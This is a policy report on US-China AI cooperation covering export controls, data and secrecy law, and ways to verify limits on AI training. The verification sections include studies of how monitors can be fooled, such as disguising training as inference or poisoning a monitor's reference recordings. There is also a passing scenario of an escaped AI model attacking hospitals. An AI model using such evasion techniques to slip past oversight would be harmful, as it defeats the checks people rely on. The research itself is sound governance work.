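China keeps a catalogue of technologies that it bans from export or allows out only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, its Commerce Ministry and Science Ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies related to large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The Commerce Ministry invited comments until 15 November (商务部, 2026).

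The draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through a website, app or programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). An American tester could therefore query a Chinese model hosted in China without triggering the proposed controls, but a Chinese company might need a licence to install a closed model on an American institute's computers.

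China's proposed export bans include the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data, and of agents that serve national defence or critical information infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). In a Q&A published as 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson gave AI that writes and mutates malicious code as another example. AI-assisted searching for software flaws would need a licence. A joint hacking test would probably involve one or both of these uses of AI, so Chinese law gives planners another reason to leave hacking out.

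The draft restricts other joint work less. It does not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The spokesperson also promised almost immediate licences for releasing AI technology as open source, for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards. The licences for joint research and standards work could cover much of Proposal B and of the work on common definitions for Proposal A. American law has no comparable fast route for joint AI safety research.

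Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before transferring ownership of any listed technology or licensing it for use abroad. They must name the recipient and the purpose, and transfers already under way must be registered too. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had completed the process for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. Registration therefore looks manageable so far, at least for well-known companies. But officials may become stricter. AsiaOne cites a July Reuters report that they had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

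### Data and state secrets

A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts deals that give China, five other countries or people connected to them access to bulk data about Americans. Health or financial records of more than 10,000 people count as bulk, for example, as do genomes of more than 100. The rule covers anonymised data too. It exempts official government business, so an American safety institute has more freedom than a private hospital that joins a test.

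Under China's 2024 provisions, an organisation generally needs a government security assessment before it exports sensitive personal information about 10,000 or more people in a year, or any data that the state considers "important". China's data rules change often, and Li's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* mentions new measures on cross-border transfers. The network of safety institutes avoided nearly all these difficulties by using invented data in its tests.

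Secrecy laws are harder to plan around. China's revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could still do harm if leaked. The term is so broad that officials can be unsure what it covers, and when unsure they will usually say nothing. American officials also need authorisation before they can give a rival classified intelligence about an attack.

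A Chinese regulation on software flaws is a particular problem for Proposal A. It forbids people to give details of undisclosed flaws to any foreign organisation other than the product's maker. Suppose an escaped AI model uses an unknown flaw in Microsoft software to attack Chinese hospitals. A Chinese security company could tell Microsoft about the flaw but could not tell the US government. The agreement that sets up the channel should therefore state which office may pass on such details and under what authority.

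The two countries' laws can also conflict. For example, an American licence may require a Chinese data centre to identify its remote users. China has a regulation against improper foreign jurisdiction, and the Shenzhen bulletin reports that China's Justice Ministry applied it in August 2026 to a European investigation of the retailer JD.com. If the ministry also applied the regulation to American inspections, a Chinese partner might have to break one country's rules to satisfy the other's.

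### Competition law and companies' own rules

When companies take part, competition law matters too. American law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. Companies can easily defend warning each other about a dangerous flaw, but an agreement to delay new models looks much more like a cartel. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

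The suit may fail, but company lawyers will probably be more cautious until a court decides. Proposal C, the verified limit on training, carries less of this legal risk if governments impose the limit by law, because each company then obeys its own government and doesn't need to make a deal with its competitors.

Leading American developers also have their own restrictions on China. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies anywhere that are majority-owned by firms from China or other unsupported regions. Even if a test were legal in both countries, the developer would still have to waive its terms.

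### Two precedents from science

The Wolf Amendment shows how a legislature can prevent cooperation by controlling the budget. Since 2011, Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a law specifically authorises it or the agency meets strict conditions. For example, NASA must consult the FBI and then certify that the work poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology.

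The amendment originally covered the White House science office in the same way. The office spent about $3,500 on talks with Chinese officials in May 2011, and congressional auditors concluded that this broke the law. The Justice Department disagreed, arguing that Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy this way. A similar clause about AI could threaten even a meeting to set up an incident channel, so planners should check each year's budget laws for such a clause.

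NASA officials also applied the amendment too broadly. In 2013, they turned Chinese scientists away from an astronomy conference in California, and several American researchers announced a boycott. Frank Wolf, the congressman behind the amendment, objected that it restricted only bilateral work and did not cover the conference. NASA then let the scientists reapply. The same distinction could help AI talks, since a law that forbids bilateral meetings may still allow multilateral ones.

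Cooperation can also survive in a narrower form, as it did under the US-China science agreement. The two countries signed it in 1979 and renewed it for decades. It lapsed in August 2024, and in December they extended it for five years, but only for basic research between their governments. The new version strengthens the provisions on researchers' safety and data sharing, but excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. A joint AI safety project therefore can't rely on it and needs its own legal basis, though negotiators could copy its method of agreeing first on which subjects to leave out.

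### Three items put through the check

The next table applies the six questions to three things that an American partner might share with a Chinese one.

| Question | Published evaluation method | Unpublished testing tool | Hosted access to a closed frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What crosses? | Know-how that anyone can read | Software, source code and explanations | Questions and answers |
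| Who may receive it? | Almost anyone, including bodies on the Entity List | Ordinary universities and institutes | Partners that the developer accepts |
| Which uses cause trouble? | Hardly any | Military and intelligence work | Military and intelligence work |
| Is there an exemption? | Yes, for published work | Perhaps, if it comes from research meant for publication | Past opinions do not treat it as an export if nobody downloads code |
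| Does it need a licence? | No | Yes, for some hacking tools and recipients on the Entity List | Probably not for a small test |
| What else can stop it? | Unpublished answers to questions | The need to keep test questions secret | The developer's terms and government pressure |

**The published method** is the easiest to share, but discussing it is riskier. A Chinese researcher may ask how the authors solved a problem that the paper doesn't mention, and the answer may be unpublished. The Americans can answer freely if the work is fundamental research. If it belongs to a company or a government laboratory, they should first check whether the law allows them to answer, or publish the answer.

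The testing tool is best split into two parts. The part that runs tests and records results can usually be made public, as Britain's *Inspect* was, after which export law no longer applies to it. The test questions can stay in their home country, because publishing them would let developers train on them, though it would also remove the legal problem. If the tool came from China instead, its owner would have to compare it with the 23 listed technologies and might have to register it, though joint research could qualify for one of the quick licences.

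Hosted access has rarely counted as an export. According to Wiley's alert, BIS found in several opinions that there was no export when foreigners used software on an American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology. The November rule narrows this position but does not fully reverse it.

Deeper access to a model carries more legal risk. If the developer turns off the model's safeguards, its answers could contain controlled know-how, for example about producing a pathogen. If testers examine the model's internals, the developer's staff may explain how they built it. A test of how the model handles ordinary tasks in Chinese avoids both problems. The partners can ask BIS for a written opinion beforehand, which is worthwhile when a mistake could lead to prosecution.

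Permission from BIS may not be enough. In autumn 2026, the White House got American companies to withhold models from the British institute just by asking, so it could surely do the same for a Chinese institute.

### Do export controls help or hurt cooperation?

Supporters of export controls say that the controls protect the lead that makes bargaining possible. They argue that a country well ahead can slow down without losing its lead, and that it has something to offer in return for a promise. AsiaOne reports that the chip controls have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding workarounds. It is less clear that the lead has produced concessions. The US and China kept chips out of their 2026 talks on AI, so Washington did not use its strongest bargaining tool there.

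Critics reply that the controls destroy the trust that an agreement needs. BIS says its November rule is meant to "undermine" Chinese companies' access to computing power, and the Chinese government can easily see that as an attempt to hold the whole country back. Controls also encourage other countries to adopt their own. The Chinese spokesperson said that the October draft followed common international practice and that all major economies had such controls. If both sides keep adding technologies to their lists, joint research will need more and more permits.

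Chip controls evidently do not prevent talks or modest agreements, contrary to the critics' strongest claim. China agreed to the incident channel in September 2026, almost four years after the first broad American controls. The November rule came on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nobody knows whether the two countries would have gone further without the controls.

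Unpredictable controls may do more damage than strict ones. Washington treated the H200 as too dangerous to sell to China, then allowed sales in exchange for a fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule, which the bureau issued under its own name. ABC News reports that Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" in relations. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably wonder which department speaks for the United States and whether a promise about chips would last.

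For Proposals A and B, the two claims conflict less than they seem to. The US lead depends mainly on large numbers of chips, whereas the incident channel and the joint test need conversations, software and perhaps eight chips on each side. The United States could keep its chip controls and issue a general licence for safety tests that both governments have approved. It would give up little of its lead and spare each project a separate legal battle.

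Proposal C is different because it limits computing power for training, which the export controls also restrict. If both countries promised to stay under a limit, China would probably object to inspections while the United States kept denying it chips. Washington could offer to relax the controls as inspectors confirmed that China was keeping its promise. The United States would then be giving up part of its lead in return for that promise, so the offer makes sense only if the inspections are reliable.

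## Choosing verification that matches the commitment

The United States and China should each make concessions in return for the other's promises about AI training only if they can check whether those promises are kept. Checking costs money and exposes secrets, so planners should match the amount of checking to the damage that undetected cheating could do.

### How much checking each proposal needs

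Proposal A, the incident channel, needs little verification. A government that receives a warning can compare it with what its own companies and hospitals report. If no warning comes, the government is no worse off than without the channel, as long as it does not take silence as proof that nothing happened. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) thought that states could already verify an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks, provided the sender could tolerate some misuse of it. They thought states could not yet verify a scheme for detecting emergencies in computer systems, and gave only a "maybe" to whether five years of serious effort would make that possible. The channel should therefore cover incidents that a government knows about, without a promise that the government will detect them all.

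Proposal B, the joint test, needs agreed methods and an audit of the results. If the model's weights are public, the partners can first confirm that they have identical copies, and then each can re-run a random sample of the other's tests. In the version costed earlier, each side produces 1,560 records. If a partner had falsified 5% of them, re-running 60 would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. Models answer partly at random, so the partners would have to fix the settings that control this, or treat a single mismatch as a reason to look closer.

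With a closed model, an audit also has to protect the developer's model and the testers' questions. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined that protected both. The participants could inspect the test code together, then run it on data they kept private from each other. The method relies on confidential computing, a feature of some chips that keeps data secret even from whoever operates the computer. Harack thinks it is ready for commercial models but might not withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. It therefore suits allies better than rivals testing with secret questions about weapons.

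Proposal C, the verified limit on training, needs continuous checks because a state could start a forbidden training run on any day in a data centre that otherwise does permitted work. Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data centre computations could not be verified in 2025 but could be after five years of serious effort.

### When proof of compliance is itself a danger

States seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though they could save a lot of money by doing so. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections could remove this fear, but states often refuse them because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. An agreement therefore has to give inspectors enough access to expose cheating without giving their side a military advantage, and sometimes no level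 of access does both.

Their mathematical model shows when a state needs inspectors at all. A state tempted to arm secretly succeeds in each period with probability λ. If it fails, its rival detects the attempt with probability τ. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, an agreement can hold if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here S is the most the cheater can lose if caught, G is what it gains if it succeeds, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose λ is 10%, τ is 20%, S is 10 and k is 1. The left side is then 2.8. If G is 30, the right side is 2 and the agreement holds. If G is 60, the right side is 5, and the rival would need to raise τ, its chance of detecting the cheating, to about 44%. If spies and satellites cannot achieve that, the agreement will need inspectors. A state that expects advanced AI to decide wars will assign G a very high value.

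Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three arms contests that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian to military models and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few supplies it had.

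In Iraq, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But Saddam lived in them, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown, so letting inspectors in could have put him at risk. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that the 2003 war would not have happened without this problem, though this is hard to prove.

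The American-Soviet treaty of 1987 on intermediate-range missiles shows how limited inspections can verify compliance while protecting secrets. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides settled on narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

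An AI data centre combines the two interwar cases. A large one is as easy to see from outside as a battleship, but its chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, much as one factory could make airliners or bombers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma, in which states want to limit a technology's military use without losing its civilian value. An inspector who enters to find out what the chips are doing might also learn how to steal the models, or which military agencies use the site.

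Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party, better remote sensing or more open societies could ease the problem. But countries are not equally open. Researchers can find many American data centres through permits and company documents, so Washington may feel, as it did with the Soviet Union, that it is already revealing more than the other side.

Factors other than secrecy also influence whether rivals accept intrusive checks. Vaynman argues in a later book, introduced in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

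### What a monitor has to rule out

A state that wants to cheat on Proposal C can lie about a run it has declared, openly declare a run that breaks the rules and hope nobody notices, use a known data centre for undeclared work, or build a secret one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a sensible cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. Excellent monitoring of known sites therefore achieves little if a rival can hide another 30,000 chips elsewhere.

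They propose six layers of verification: security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle cover all four routes. Satellite images and inspections support these layers. The table lists the main methods.

| Method | What it shows | What else it may reveal | How a state could evade it |
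|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip counts | How many chips each site should hold | Owners and locations | Leave out smuggled chips or whole sites |
| Satellite and power data | Where large sites are | Little that a rival could not already find out | Use small or disguised sites |
| Inspections | Whether the declared chips are there | Layout, security and staff routines | Delay access or move the work |
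| Power sensors | Whether a chip is training a model | Patterns of use, perhaps details of the model | Disguise the training or spoil the reference data |
| Network taps | Whether traffic matches the declared work | Very little, if the design works | Use a connection that bypasses the tap |
| Features built into chips | Which code and data a chip used | Everything on the chip, if its security fails | Hack the chip or copy its secret key |
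| Re-running samples | Whether a declared run produced the declared result | Code, data and weights, unless the site is secure | Forge records that pass the check |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Plans and secret projects | Any secret the staff know | Use few people and keep them loyal |

### Finding the chips

Inspectors would first compare each country's declaration of its chips with sales and production records. This is practical because so few companies make the essential parts. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), one company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced AI chips, three make the fast memory those chips need, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines.

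New chips are easier to track than old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite public estimates that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. China would be especially reluctant to declare its smuggled chips.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or chiller plants that look out of place on a small building. One image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that level. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A 100-chip facility fits in a 12-metre container.

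Electricity records have similar limits. A constant 10-megawatt load stands out to a utility, but it could be a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out that a state is hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They add that their 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public data and that intelligence agencies may do better.

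### Watching known data centres

Inspections could start immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Counting does not show what the chips are doing, so to learn that, inspectors would need either access to the code or instruments that work without that access.

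**Power sensors** have the best published test results. Training leaves a recognisable trace because the chip's power use dips briefly each time it updates the model's weights. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded its power use as it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

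They then tried to disguise training as inference. With three of the four disguises, software that had not been trained on the disguise caught at least 99% of the training. The fourth mixed small updates to a few weights with ordinary inference, and the software caught only 48 to 88%. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%, so anyone cheating this way would need more chips or more time.

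*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that uses recordings of permitted work only and flags anything that looks different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But it was easy to defeat. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed all the training in a run that mixed training with inference. A simple test would not have exposed the fault, because the monitor still recognised undisguised training more than 99% of the time and raised no false alarms that might have warned an inspector.

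Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. Nobody has published a similar test on a cluster training a frontier model. Inspectors would also have to make the reference recordings under close supervision or on their own hardware.

**Network taps** check the data that enters and leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a gateway that computes a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data in a secure facility. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting it.

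Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other, because the operator can watch everything that goes to the inspectors. The gateway is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. It would make it hard to send the results of forbidden training out through the network, but it would not directly prevent the training. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the results out on a disk.

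A cruder option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips that can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. Such a group could still be used to answer users' questions, but could not efficiently join a large training run. This needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to code.

**Features built into chips** could give the most detailed evidence. Confidential computing is already available on Nvidia's recent chips, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. Better versions would take several years to design and deploy. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China would have to trust Nvidia and the United States would have to trust Huawei.

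Devices outside the chip avoid some of this. Harack and colleagues think engineers could build and install them in as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about one kind, a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case. They estimate that designing and testing it would take under two years, after which engineers could add it to existing chips.

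**Re-running samples** tests whether a declared training run happened as described. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector picks a segment, repeats it and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this method as still needing research and development. It is difficult partly because the same calculation can give slightly different results each time, which could let a developer hide something, and partly because the inspector needs the code, data and weights.

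Harack and colleagues propose doing this work in a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard, and where neither could see the other's data. No such centre exists yet.

Engineers have begun to combine these methods. Amodo, a hardware company, describes its pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot uses network taps and re-runs calculations on a rack of H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted instruments to racks of H100s. It lets a government-funded team try to defeat them and publish the results, including failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in the field and hosted the chip used in both sensor studies, so the outside team's tests of Lucid's instruments may provide more useful evidence.

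### Asking the people who work there

A secret training programme needs engineers, and one of them might report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to start now and think interviews could follow soon after. Both can uncover any kind of cheating, including hidden data centres with no sensors attached. Barnett adds in *The Closing Window* (2026) that few researchers can advance the most capable models, so others might notice if a government recruited the best of them into a secret project.

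How well whistleblowing works as verification depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, which outsiders cannot measure. A Chinese engineer may have far more to fear from going to a journalist than an American one. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own state, but an inspector could not easily tell whether such protection worked. American negotiators would probably see a lack of Chinese whistleblowers as weaker evidence of compliance than Chinese negotiators would see a lack of American ones.

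If the two countries signed Proposal C at the end of 2026, they would have to rely mainly on chip registers, inspections and informants. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* separates methods that need little or no access from those that need the suspected state's permission, and most methods ready for use inside a data centre need permission. Scher and Thiergart are optimistic because physical access can often replace missing technology. If Coe and Vaynman are right, though, physical access may be the hardest thing to get a rival to accept. The methods that would protect secrets best, such as the gateway and the neutral data centre, still have to be built.

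### How many chips a forbidden run needs

The number of chips in a forbidden run determines which methods can find it. Suppose the limit is 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed. In 100 days, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> calculations. A 100-day run at the limit would therefore need about 29,000 chips and 29 megawatts of power, and satellites should be able to find a site that large.

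Training methods keep improving, so developers need less computation each year to reach the same ability. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the same result takes about 3,200 chips two years later. Barnett cites estimates of this improvement ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. The table shows what these estimates imply, with 10 times as a middle case.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips after one year | Chips after two years | Time until fewer than 10,000 are enough |
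|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9,600 | 3,200 | 12 months |
| 10 times | 2,900 | 290 | 5 to 6 months |
| 60 times | 480 | 8 | 3 months |

The figure of eight chips is an extrapolation that nobody should take literally. But even at the slowest rate, satellites stop being useful after about a year. Faster chips shorten that time further. Nvidia's B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H200 by the performance measure in American export rules, so about 12,700 B200s could do the original run. But each B200 uses more power, so the site would shrink less than the number of chips.

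A developer that wants to cheat can cut the number of chips it needs from 29,000 to about 9,600, without waiting for further progress, by training for 300 days instead of 100. It could also split the 29,000 chips among ten sites, with 2,900 at each, if it can train across distant sites without losing much speed. Harack and colleagues assume that this will become possible because they want their proposals to work under pessimistic conditions.

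The roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced would be enough for about 35 such runs if every chip were as fast as an H100. Satellites would therefore be a poor basis for verifying Proposal C. A complete chip register would matter much more, and the parties would need it while a secret run still requires thousands of chips.

Baker and colleagues doubt that states can enforce any fixed limit on computation indefinitely. They see verification as a way to track the most advanced models so that governments can prepare defences before others acquire the same abilities. If they are right, the parties to Proposal C should present it as a way to gain a few years, and decide beforehand how to use them.

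### What nuclear agreements and surveillance flights teach

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the Americans doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from a distance. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, first in Nevada and then near Semipalatinsk. The treaty came into force in 1990 with stricter verification rules.

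The United States and China could try something similar with AI chips at little cost. Each could attach its sensors to a rack with nothing secret on it while the other tried to hide a training run there. They would have to guard against tampering, as in any joint research on verification, but they would learn which instruments work before either had to rely on them.

Surveillance flights show the value of limiting what a sensor can see. Eisenhower first proposed "Open Skies" in the 1950s, but Moscow refused. War on the Rocks points out that the plan would have given the Americans an intelligence windfall, because Soviet security depended on hiding how weak the country was. The treaty signed in 1992 capped the resolution of ordinary cameras at about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a lorry. Members could inspect each other's aircraft and obtain copies of the photographs.

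Data centre sensors could have a similar cap. Gargiulo and Kulp mention that attackers have used physical signals from chips to recover parts of secret models. They found that their software worked almost as well after they cut the sampling rate from 10 million measurements a second to about 39,000. The parties could therefore agree on a slow sensor that detects training but probably reveals less about the model, though someone would have to test how much it still reveals.

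START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, offers a standard for deciding how much verification is enough. American officials, who did not expect to catch every violation, asked whether they could collect the necessary information, judge whether a violation mattered militarily, and find out in time to respond. Under Proposal C, 30,000 undeclared chips would clearly matter and ten would not. The threshold for concern lies somewhere in between and falls every year as training becomes more efficient, so the parties would have to keep revising it. Whether a state has time to respond depends on how fast a violator could gain an advantage, which needs a separate estimate.

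Sceptics of arms control say that responding to violations is harder than detecting them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Better sensors would not solve this problem, but the parties could reduce it by stating in the agreement what follows a confirmed violation, for example that the other side may resume training at once.

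### Could governments lose the means of restraint?

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that by the time governments want to restrain AI, they may no longer be able to. *The Closing Window* lists 15 ways this could happen, from smuggled chips to war between the United States and China. It classes four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. Those five are continued progress in training methods, a new approach to AI that needs much less computation, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can spread by itself.

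Barnett mainly argues that training is much easier to control than use. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a model but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Governments would therefore have to act before anyone trains such a model. Barnett recommends that they start registering chips, pay for research on monitoring, require developers to report new abilities, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips.

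One weakness is that Barnett cannot say when the window will close and admits there may be no clear sign, so a government cannot tell whether it has five years or is already too late. The argument also gives little weight to advances in verification. Sensors and taps improved during 2026, so some kinds of restraint may become easier to verify even as others become harder.

The advice on chips also creates a conflict. Barnett wants governments to build trust with China, but also to keep chipmaking concentrated, partly through export controls that make trust harder to build. Steering small customers to rented computers would also give more power to a few cloud companies, and Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate power and information if nobody sets limits.

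These objections apply less to the cheaper measures. A chip register and a research programme would help enforce export controls even if governments never agreed to any restraints.

### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) also describe a strict version of Proposal C in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop development of AI much more capable than people at every mental task until developers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement and could admit other states.

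The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored site, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. People could keep using existing models. The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable or undermine verification, because a limit on computation becomes less effective as methods improve.

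The chip rule helps enforce the ban more than it helps enforce the lower threshold. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, but only 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup>. A small laboratory could therefore carry out a run that needed approval without owning enough chips to trigger an inspection.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge serious drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and some governments could abuse the new powers. They argue that these drawbacks are better than even a 10% chance of human extinction, but concede that the political will does not exist yet. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller, or expects safety research to succeed sooner, will weigh the drawbacks differently.

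Even for someone who shares the fears behind the draft, its ban on research is the weakest part. Inspectors can count chips, but they would need interviews and informants to find forbidden research. A government that already refuses inspections of its military data centres would hardly open its secret research programmes. The draft is also partly out of date, because it is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, and that automation has begun.

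The low threshold makes hidden training hard to find. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations needs only about 290 chips for 100 days, far too few for satellites to detect, so the draft depends on finding nearly every chip at the start. A limit of 10<sup>27</sup>, which two other proposals use, would allow much more capable models, but a run above it would need about 290,000 chips and 290 megawatts. Even if training became three times as efficient every year, it would take about three years for that requirement to fall to 10,000 chips. Rivals that want a limit they can verify soon would have to start near the higher figure and lower it as their chip registers and instruments improved.

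## Estimating how long an agreement on limits can hold

Under Proposal C, the verified limit on training, each country needs inspectors to detect a rival's secret programme in time to respond before the rival gains a dangerous advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long countries would have to respond, using a mathematical model that combines the capability gap, the growth of compute and the cost of monitoring.

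The model's inputs are illustrative. Gan, an economist, took some from a scenario and simply chose others, so the dates that follow are not forecasts. The model is useful mainly for showing which quantities matter and what happens when they change.

### The pause that the model tests

Gan wanted to test Plan A, a proposal from a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 so that neither has to race to build superintelligence. They halt frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume it in 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move them to data centres that the other side can audit. The forecasters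 think China might accept because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

Gan models a 36-month pause in which both countries stop capability research but continue safety research. This is stricter than Proposal C. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training computation does not stop progress, because developers keep finding better methods and data. If the follower closed the gap this way, Proposal C would leave less time to respond than a full pause.

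### Why a six-month lag can give twelve months

Suppose the leader stops and the follower does not. The follower's own research adds a points of capability a month. Knowledge that spreads from the leader, for example through distillation or theft, closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G when the leader stops, it then shrinks as follows:

G(t) = (G + a/δ)e<sup>−δt</sup> − a/δ

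Setting G(t) to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

For example, if the gap is 60 points and both countries have been gaining 10 points a month, the lag is six months. If the follower gets 2 of its 10 points from its own research and 8 from the leader, δ is 8/60, or about 13%, and the formula gives a catch-up time of 12 months. The follower catches up quickly at first, then slows as there is less left to copy. After six months, the gap is down to 19 points and the leader's knowledge adds only 2.5 points a month.

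The extra time depends on how much the follower copies from the leader. A six-month lag would give 8.3 months if half the follower's progress came from the leader, and six months if none did.

Nobody has measured what share of China's progress comes from the leader. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the American lead is 4 to 8 months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan calculates that for both estimates to be true, the share must be between 58% and 94%. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up over time, the share is 81% at first and δ is 10.6%. The model therefore explains the one-year catch-up time but assumes it rather than deriving it.

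A leader can lengthen the catch-up time by slowing the spread of its knowledge or by slowing the follower's own research. In Gan's model, halving the rate of spread adds 2.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. Gan does not compare the costs, but the result supports improving security at American laboratories, which requires no agreement with China.

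### The payoffs of racing and restraint

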